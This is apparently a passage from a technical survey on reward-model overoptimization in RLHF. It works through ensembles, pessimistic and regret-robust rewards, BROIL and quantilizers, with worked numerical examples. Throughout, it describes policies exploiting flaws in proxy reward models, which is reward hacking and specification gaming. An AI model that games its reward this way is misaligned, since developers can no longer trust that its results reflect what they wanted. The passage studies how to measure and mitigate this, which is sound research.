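Gao and colleagues set out the procedure in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 family. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and plotted the proxy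 and gold rewards against the KL divergence from the starting model.

They made the scores comparable by shifting them so that the starting model averaged zero, and by scaling the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting model's average.

With best-of-n sampling, a single pool of responses gives the whole curve. Researchers draw $N$ responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy reward, lowest first. In a random selection of $n$ of them, the response in position $i$ has the highest proxy reward with probability

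$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for any $n$ up to $N$. For a pool of four and $n=2$, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a-b\log d)$$

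The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$.

To measure the performance cost of robustness, a researcher runs the procedure once with ordinary training and once with the robust method. The gap between the two proxy curves is the nominal cost if the proxy is the nominal objective. The gap between the two gold curves estimates the true cost. Most papers on language models report only the gold curves, which is why so many of them find that robustness improves results.

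Aouad and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The peak rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0% of the variance against 99.2%, so it is better established that the growth is slow than that it has this exact form.

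In both experiments, the gold model supplies the labels and also scores the result, so the labels cannot differ systematically from the "truth". Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

### Best checkpoint or last checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training. When the gold reward rises and then falls, the measured cost depends on which checkpoint the researcher scores. Suppose that ordinary selection follows the best-of-n formula with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, a robust method follows it with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, and the experiment ends at a KL divergence of 9:

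| Where the researcher reads the curves | Ordinary | Robust | True cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own peak | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both at a divergence of 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both at the end | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

Scoring each method at its best checkpoint favours ordinary training, because picking that checkpoint requires the gold reward and protects against overoptimization in a way the ordinary method doesn't by itself. Scoring the last checkpoint favours the robust method, because it counts against the ordinary one any optimization that a careful developer might have avoided. The size of that penalty depends on how far the researcher runs the optimization. If the same experiment ran to a divergence of 16, the ordinary method's score would be back at zero and the robust method would lead by 0.80.

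Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report both readings. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question, and each selection rule picked one. The questions have known answers, so the experiment needs no gold model. The table gives the percentage of correct picks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks:

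| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the pessimistic rule leads by 3.3 points at the peak and by 9.6 at the end, which is stronger evidence than a lead at the end alone. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 15.5% over the reward model's final accuracy. Judging by their table, that figure compares the pessimistic rule's best score with the ordinary rule's final score. Comparing the two final scores gives 13.4%.

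The bottom row works like the false-reward control from offline reinforcement learning. Picking the most typical answer, without using the reward, does nearly as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on BigBench-Hard. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding odd answers, such as those that ignore the required format, and less from using the reward more carefully.

The best checkpoint's score is also biased upward because it is the highest of several noisy averages. A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half.

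### Stopping without a gold judge

Developers would need robust training less if they could find the true peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A penalty or stopping rule doesn't help much unless the developer knows how strict to make it.

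The signals that training itself produces are poor guides to when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for a platform that runs many RLHF jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing jobs and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same time in both kinds of job. A rule that used an outside evaluation score stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, similarly consider validation loss too loose a proxy for the quality of what the model writes.

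*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect exploitation of the reward model during training without a judge. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. A developer can use the share of such outliers to decide when to stop training. But a fault that the starting model already had would not stand out this way, so training could amplify it undetected.

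A study of robustness should report three comparisons between methods: at their best checkpoints, at their final checkpoints, and at the checkpoints where a developer without the gold reward would have stopped training. The third comes closest to measuring the performance a developer will actually lose, but it is the one papers most often leave out.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Most robust training of language models starts from a reward-model ensemble, several reward models that researchers train for the same task. If $r_1,\dots,r_J$ are the scores that the $J$ members give a response, the three usual rules are

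$$\text{mean: } \bar r=\frac1J\sum_j r_j \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_j r_j \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2$$

The mean involves no caution. The minimum treats the members as an uncertainty set and takes the worst case separately for each response. The variance penalty lies between the two for moderate values of $\lambda$. Suppose that a developer has to choose between two responses:

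| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Agreed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean selects the disputed response, and the other two rules select the agreed one. If the mean is the nominal objective, caution has a nominal cost of 0.4. The true cost is 1 if the four high scores are correct, and −2 if the fifth model detected a fault that the others missed.

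Using the minimum or the variance also requires the ensemble members to share a zero point, because comparisons determine each member's scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. If one member's constant is very low, its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble acts as a single model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. The mean needs no correction, because adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not change which response has the highest mean.

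### Gains from five-member ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules by the gold-reward procedure. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Since human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, Coste and colleagues ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong.

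Best-of-n sampling went as far as $n=12{,}500$, a divergence of about 8.4 nats. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. There was no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty in either case, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

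These are final scores, so they favour the robust methods. The baseline is also a single reward model, so the figures combine the effect of averaging with the effect of caution. Averaging five models reduces noise even without caution, and the mean rule also improved on the baseline. The difference between the mean and the other two rules measures the effect of caution, and it appeared mainly with noisy labels.

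In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, which holds the policy close to its starting point, eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. Training with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and performance fell a good deal. In this experiment, hedging over reward models with a small penalty therefore prevented overoptimization with less loss of performance than a large penalty alone.

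Afrin and Shihab found a modest gain from ensembles and no clear gain from caution. They compared six rules on an ensemble of five scoring models, with 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. On average, the five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. Choosing by the ensemble's mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by its minimum score did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. None of the rules was reliably better or worse than the mean. The language model solved only about 3% of its attempts, so a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

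The horizontal axis of these plots, which shows divergence from the starting model, also needs care. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimate the divergence as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the starting model's. This estimate is accurate only for small changes. If the log-ratio were 4 for every response, the true divergence would be 4 and the estimate would be 8. Eisenstein and colleagues object that Coste and colleagues take their points from the middle of training runs. A model at a given divergence may not yet have reached the highest reward attainable there, so a gap between two curves may reflect how quickly each method trains. To avoid this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty strength, roughly to convergence.

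### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For the middle size, accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and assistant answers.

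An ensemble can use the disagreement among reward models. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and they did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

Some faults persisted with every ensemble because all its members rewarded them. Summarizers became too brief when Eisenstein and colleagues trained them for factual accuracy, and too wordy when they trained them for overall quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. If five members each give a response 2 points, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean are all 2, even if the response deserves −1.

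Coste and colleagues could hardly have found this, because their wrong labels came from a simulated error rate. Random mistakes have no consistent pattern to learn, so each ensemble member errs differently. Annotators who prefer long answers would give all five members the same bias. The 75% gain under label noise is therefore poor evidence about biased annotators, though it is good evidence about careless ones.

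### One formula for the three rules

The robust reward of Hahami and colleagues, which came up earlier as a way to set the amount of caution, also connects the three rules. It is the lowest total an adversary can reach by replacing the developer's belief $p$ about a response's reward (for example, an equal chance for each member's score) with another distribution $Q$, at a charge of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence:

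$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards,

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $r=-\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)}-\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the expression in braces into

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

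Only the first term depends on $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

It approaches the mean as $\beta$ becomes very large and the minimum as $\beta$ becomes very small. For mild caution, it is approximately the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/2\beta$.

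For the disputed response, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, the calculation at $\beta=1$ is

$$-\log\frac{4e^{-2}+e^{1}}{5}=-\log 0.652=0.43$$

The adversary has raised the weight of the dissenting model from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average reward to −0.50, and the charge for doing so is 0.93. The variance formula comes close here but fails for a stronger adversary:

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Variance approximation |
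|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.2 |

At $\beta=0.25$ the approximation is more than a point below the lowest score any member gave. The exact reward always lies within the range of the members' scores and, with $J$ members, is at most $\beta\log J$ above the minimum.

The table uses the variance formula of Hahami and colleagues, which divides the sum of squares by $J-1$. Coste and colleagues divide by $J$, which gives 0.68 and −1.48 instead. With five members, the same $\lambda$ therefore produces a 25% larger penalty under Hahami and colleagues' formula. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. If a developer doubles all the rewards, the variance quadruples, and $\lambda$ has to be halved to leave the choices unchanged.

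Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the KL penalty on the policy, which would spare developers from tuning $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their experiments, so this shortcut would make $\lambda$ equal to 50. They used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in a reinforcement-learning run. With $\lambda$ at 50, the disputed response would score −88.6 by the variance formula and −0.98 by the exact one. The shortcut is workable only with the exact formula or a much stronger KL penalty.

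Five members also give only a very rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of an estimate from $J$ members is $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$ times the true variance, or 71% of it for five members. Reducing this to 20% would take 51 members.

The formula also doesn't prove that a developer should be pessimistic, because its minus sign comes from the decision to guard against an adversary. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training to derive a version with the opposite sign, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, in which uncertainty raises a response's reward. At $\beta=1$, this version gives the disputed response a reward of 1.79, compared with its mean of 1.4.

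### Mixing the nominal and worst-case objectives

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, keep the worst case but give it only part of the weight. If $N(\pi)$ is a policy's nominal value and $W(\pi)$ its worst-case value over the uncertainty set, both after the KL penalty, they maximize

$$w\,N(\pi)+(1-w)\,W(\pi)$$

They reject the pure worst case ($w=0$) because it tends to produce mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on specifying the uncertainty set correctly, which is hard for language models. The pure worst case can also throw away information in a nominal reward that is close to the truth.

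The weight has a direct reading as a price. The mixed optimum scores at least as well on this objective as the nominal optimum does, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$\text{nominal cost}\le\frac{1-w}{w}\times\text{protection}$$

If training finds the optimum at $w=0.4$, the developer gives up at most 1.5 points of nominal value per point of protection. The same limit applies to each further step. In the file-clearing example, moving from Mixed to Cautious gives up 1.33 points of nominal value per point of protection. Cautious is therefore optimal at $w=0.4$, but Mixed is optimal at $w=0.5$, where the limit is 1. A developer who can say how much nominal value a point of protection is worth can therefore set $w$ before training.

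Yan and colleagues' formulation takes the worst case of the average over all prompts, while the minimum rule takes the worst case for each response. For the same ensemble, using the average is less conservative, as with the penalties in offline reinforcement learning.

To save compute, Yan and colleagues build their uncertainty set from several output heads on one shared model. Each head produces a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. The choice of nominal head can greatly change a response's score. At $w=0.4$, the disputed response scores 0.2 if one of the four agreeing heads is nominal, but −1 if the dissenting head is.

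Their clearest demonstration is a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and a perfect annotator. Training on the nominal reward model alone failed to find the best policy, but the mixed objective with three extra reward models and $w=0.4$ found it. They also report better results than standard RLHF on most benchmarks they tried with a real language model.

### What several reward models cost to train and run

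An ensemble can require a lot of compute even if it doesn't reduce the model's quality. The amount depends mainly on where the members' diversity comes from. Coste and colleagues only fine-tuned five copies of an existing model, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference in most cases. The more diverse ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues required five pretraining runs, which few developers would fund at the scale of a modern model. Yan and colleagues used heads that share one model, which takes little compute, but the heads probably share many of the same errors.

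Every response that the policy writes during training also needs a score from each member. As a rough guide, the arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Beside a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, replacing one reward model of 44 million with five adds about 12% to the work of generating and scoring a response. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the work almost triples. (Scoring runs faster than generation for the same arithmetic, so the increase in time would be smaller.)

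After reinforcement learning, the developer can discard the ensemble, and the finished model takes no more compute to run than one trained without it. Methods that run when a user asks a question add computation every time. For example, computing the penalty of Yu and colleagues takes two more forward passes for each candidate answer, although these can run in parallel with the scoring.

Barla and colleagues train several lightweight versions of the policy on separate parts of the data, without a reward model, and favour responses to which all the versions assign high probability. One version proposes a response, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on the version least favourable to it. Leaving aside a correction for each version's scale, the overall chance of acceptance is the probability mass that all the versions share. If that is 0.5, a response takes two attempts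 on average, and if it is 0.01, a hundred. Users therefore wait longest for answers to the questions on which the versions differ most. Barla and colleagues also give a faster approximation that works token by token.

Measuring the performance cost also takes computing time. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or about a fifth of a second per response. Researchers who compare several best-of-n rules can reuse the same pool, because the rules differ only in how they rank the responses. In reinforcement learning, every rule and every setting needs its own training run.

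### Signs of a bad measurement

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook because robust methods have more settings to tune. If a team tries four KL penalties for ordinary training, and each of those four with five values of $\lambda$ for the variance penalty, it picks the best of 4 scores for ordinary training and the best of 20 for the variance penalty. Even if every setting were equally good, the best of 20 would be higher by about 0.84 standard deviations of the noise on average, through luck alone. A fair study gives each method the same number of trials and scores the winners on new prompts. The information used to choose the settings also matters. In their main reinforcement-learning comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold reward, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

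A judge that is related to the proxy tends to overstate the performance cost of robustness. Ordinary training exploits the proxy's errors more fully than robust training does, and a judge with the same errors gives the resulting responses higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its picks higher than models from other runs did. Their main judge, a larger T5 model, was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so they added a second judge, PaLM 2, that was not trained on those data. It compared each pair of responses in both orders to cancel any preference for the first. If two such judges disagree about which method is better, the comparison doesn't reliably show whether robustness lowers or raises performance.

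A single training run provides little evidence about a small difference in performance. Coste and colleagues averaged three reinforcement-learning runs in their main comparison but used one run in most others, because they saw little variation. Even with three paired runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average difference, compared with 0.7 for ten. Afrin and Shihab ran a three-seed training pilot and concluded that it could neither show a benefit nor rule out one large enough to matter.

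Finally, a study that tests only one size of uncertainty set, or one value of $\lambda$, may give unrepresentative results. In the choice between the disputed and the agreed response, the variance penalty changes which one is selected at $\lambda=0.28$. A researcher who tested only $\lambda=0.2$ would find no nominal cost and no protection, while one who tested only $\lambda=0.5$ would find a nominal cost of 0.4 and a protection of 2.

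## Lowering the cost with a different criterion

In the file-clearing example, a developer who replaced worst-case value with worst-case regret chose Mixed instead of Cautious, which reduced the nominal cost from 50 points to 10 with the same hypotheses and available policies. Several methods likewise keep the uncertainty about the reward but change how it affects the choice of policy.

### Weighing average return against the tail

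Brown and colleagues designed their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), for agents that learn a task from demonstrations. Demonstrations rarely settle what the reward function is, so the agent works with a probability distribution over many candidates. BROIL picks the policy that maximizes

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi,r)\big]+(1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big[V(\pi,r)\big]$$

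The first term is the policy's average return over the reward functions, and the second is its tail average. The mixed objective of Yan and colleagues has the same form, so the weight again limits the loss in average return, to $(1-w)/w$ points for each point gained in the tail average.

If the developer of the file-clearing assistant uses the worst 5% as the tail, the tail contains only Keepsake. Mixed then scores $20+62w$ and Cautious scores 50, so Mixed scores higher for any $w$ above 0.48. If the tail is the worst fifth, the two policies tie on it, so Mixed scores higher with even a tiny weight on average return.

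A linear program finds the exact optimum for problems with a manageable number of states. Its variables are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return under any one reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The constraints require that the frequencies not be negative and that visits to a state equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from elsewhere. For the tail average, the program adds a threshold and, for each sampled reward function, the amount by which the return falls below it. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

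In one experiment, a factory must decide when to replace worn machine parts. At each of four stages of a machine's ageing, it either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and the possible losses grow as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these cost distributions and used the worst 1% as the tail. With $w=1$, the factory never replaces parts, while with $w=0$ it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. The researchers plot the trade-off as a curve and report that, between these extremes, the tail average improves greatly for a small loss of average return. The far end of that curve depends on few data, because the worst 1% of 2,000 reward functions is only 20.

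In another experiment, an agent has to reach an exit on a grid of white and red cells. It has seen one demonstration, which kept to white cells, but from some starting points the shortest route crosses red ones. With $w=0$ and the worst 5% as the tail, the agent takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may be penalized too and a short route limits the possible loss. If the developer instead measures each return relative to the demonstrator's, the same $w$ makes the agent guard against doing worse than the demonstrator. It then avoids red cells completely, because the demonstrator never entered one.

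The second version of BROIL had a higher average return and a higher tail average than an older worst-case method, which produced an erratic policy that did not always reach the exit quickly. This is unsurprising, because Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the two quantities that BROIL maximizes, over the distribution of reward functions that it used. But the result does show that the older method gave up average return without getting a better tail average.

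BROIL needs a distribution over reward functions, and producing one usually means solving the task again for each candidate. Language-model developers use the members of an ensemble in place of samples from that distribution, but these can be a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, partly because all the members came from the same language model.

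### Sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A developer who has no list of reward hypotheses can still limit how far a system departs from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed doing this with a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

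Let $b(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under ordinary behaviour and $c(a)$ a hidden cost that the proxy reward leaves out. The quantilizer picks no action more than $1/q$ times as often as ordinary behaviour does, so if hidden costs are never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. With $q=0.1$, the average hidden cost is at most ten times its usual level.

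Suppose that human technicians who clear disks destroy an irreplaceable file in one job out of 1,000, at a hidden cost of 200 points. Their average hidden cost is 0.2 points per job. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour destroys such a file in at most one job out of 100, an average hidden cost of at most 2 points. If the technicians' proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, the results for different values of $q$ are:

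| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy score | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 60.0 | 0.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 2 | 75.5 |
| 0.05 | 80.6 | 4 | 76.6 |
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

If the best available plan scores 100 on the proxy, the 0.1-quantilizer has a nominal cost of 22.5 points. A system that always chose the plan with the highest proxy score might destroy a file every time, which would give it a true score of −100. The guaranteed score is highest near $q=0.05$. As $q$ falls below that, the limit on hidden cost rises faster than the proxy score.

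Best-of-ten sampling has the same limit, because it cannot pick any response more than ten times as often as the original model produces it. But its average proxy score in this example would be 75.4, compared with 77.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility for a given limit of this kind.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the quantilizer as a worst-case choice over an uncertainty set containing every hidden cost function whose average under ordinary behaviour is no more than some limit. The guarantee requires only a tolerable loss of performance because this set excludes the possibility that ordinary behaviour is itself disastrous. If the technicians regularly destroyed files, a limit of ten times their usual loss would not be reassuring.

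The guarantee also weakens if ordinary behaviour has hidden benefits. Suppose an action can have a hidden benefit of up to one point. The average hidden effect could still be −0.2 if nine-tenths of the technicians' actions each had a hidden benefit of one point and the top tenth each did 11 points of hidden harm. The limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden harm then rises from 2 points to 11. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

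Long tasks are another difficulty. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps, with $q=0.1$, can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor to at most ten, but the developer then needs a realistic distribution over them. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

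Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers got a higher true score than the maximizer on all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with $q=0.01$ on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games would be about four games.

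### Guarding against regret instead of low value

Wang and colleagues keep the uncertainty set around a learned reward but replace worst-case value with worst-case regret. For a given prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy produces it. The set contains every reward vector whose total error across all responses is at most the budget $\delta$.

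If the developer cares about worst-case value, the most harmful error lowers the reward of the policy's most probable response by the whole budget. The value-robust policy therefore maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\,\max_i \pi_i$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, whether or not it concentrates on responses the proxy ranks highly.

For regret, the most harmful error raises the reward of a single response by $\delta$. If that is response $i$, the best policy in hindsight always produces it and gets $\hat r_i+\delta$, while the chosen policy gets only $\delta\pi_i$ more than before. The regret-robust policy therefore minimizes

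$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Take three responses with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and a budget of 0.5:

| Policy | Probabilities | Nominal value | Nominal cost | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value-robust | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret-robust | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

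The regret-robust policy loses less nominal value than the value-robust policy, but it gives less protection (0.09 versus 0.15). Both lose 0.67 points of nominal value per point of worst-case value gained, so the regret-robust policy is no more efficient by that measure. Its advantage appears in the last column, where the value-robust policy does worse than the policy with no protection.

A rule called water-filling gives the regret-robust probabilities. It lowers a threshold $t$ from the top reward until the amounts by which rewards exceed it add up to the budget. Here the threshold stops at 0.65, because the excesses of 0.35 and 0.15 add up to 0.5. Each response's probability is its share of that total, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. The third response's reward is below the threshold, so its probability is zero.

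In general, let $t_0$ be the threshold found this way. The full rule uses the smallest $t\ge t_0$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,\hat r_i>t}\big(\hat r_1-\hat r_i\big)\le\delta$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the highest proxy reward. Every other response gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its reward is above the threshold and zero if not, and the top response gets whatever is left. This extra condition matters when many responses are nearly as good as the best one, since hedging against all of them at once would lose too much nominal value.

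The two criteria respond differently as the budget grows:

| Budget | Value-robust probabilities | Nominal cost | Regret-robust probabilities | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.16 |

As the budget changes, the value-robust policy jumps from one even split to the next, so a small mistake in the budget can have a large effect on performance. The regret-robust policy changes gradually. With a very large budget, both policies approach equal probabilities for every possible response, and for a language model nearly all of those responses would be gibberish. With a KL penalty, more caution instead moves the policy back toward the reference model's behaviour.

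Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-robust policy's true value is at least as high as the value-robust policy's whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. But neither kind of robustness is needed in that case, because always giving the top-ranked response is best. The value-robust policy can do better when the ranking is wrong. If the true rewards in the example are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, which is within the budget, the value-robust policy scores 0.75, the regret-robust policy 0.69 and the nominal policy 0.60.

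### Turning the regret criterion into a reward bonus

A language model has too many possible responses for us to calculate the probabilities directly, but training can still move towards them by changing the reward. The gradient of the regret objective is the same as for ordinary training, except that the response with the highest level $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ gets a reward bonus of $\delta$.

In the example, when the model always gives the first response, the levels are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The second response has the highest level, so it gets the bonus, which raises its reward from 0.8 to 1.3, and training shifts probability towards it. Once its probability passes 0.3, the first response has the higher level and gets the bonus. The point where the two levels balance is the water-filling solution. This method adds reward to promising responses that the model rarely gives, whereas most robust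 methods subtract reward from uncertain responses.

Training uses only a few sampled responses to each prompt, which may not include the one with the highest level overall. Wang and colleagues therefore spread the bonus over the sampled responses in proportion to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/T}$. A low temperature $T$ stays closer to the exact objective, while a high one makes the estimate from a few samples more stable. They also let the budget grow with the KL divergence from the starting model, reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from that model. They do not add a KL penalty. The method adds negligible computation compared with generating and scoring the responses, which is an advantage over an ensemble.

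The practical formula has a weakness, however. Whole responses have extremely small probabilities, so the method replaces each one with its share $p_k$ of the total for the group. With $G$ responses in the group and a rescaled budget $\tilde\delta$, the bonus for response $k$ is

$$\tilde\delta\,G\,\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_l e^{a_l}/p_l},\qquad a_k=\frac{\hat r_k-\tilde\delta p_k}{T}$$

If two responses have equal rewards and are equally likely, a rescaled budget of 5 and a temperature of 2 give each a bonus of 2.5. If one is instead a million times as likely as the other, the larger bonus is only 0.00001. Differences in likelihood of that size are ordinary, because two 100-token responses differ by a factor of a million if one has a typical token probability just 15% higher than the other's. If the code uses the probabilities of whole responses, as the paper describes, the bonus may often be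 close to zero, and the method would then hardly differ from the one it modifies. Replications should record the size of the bonus during training.

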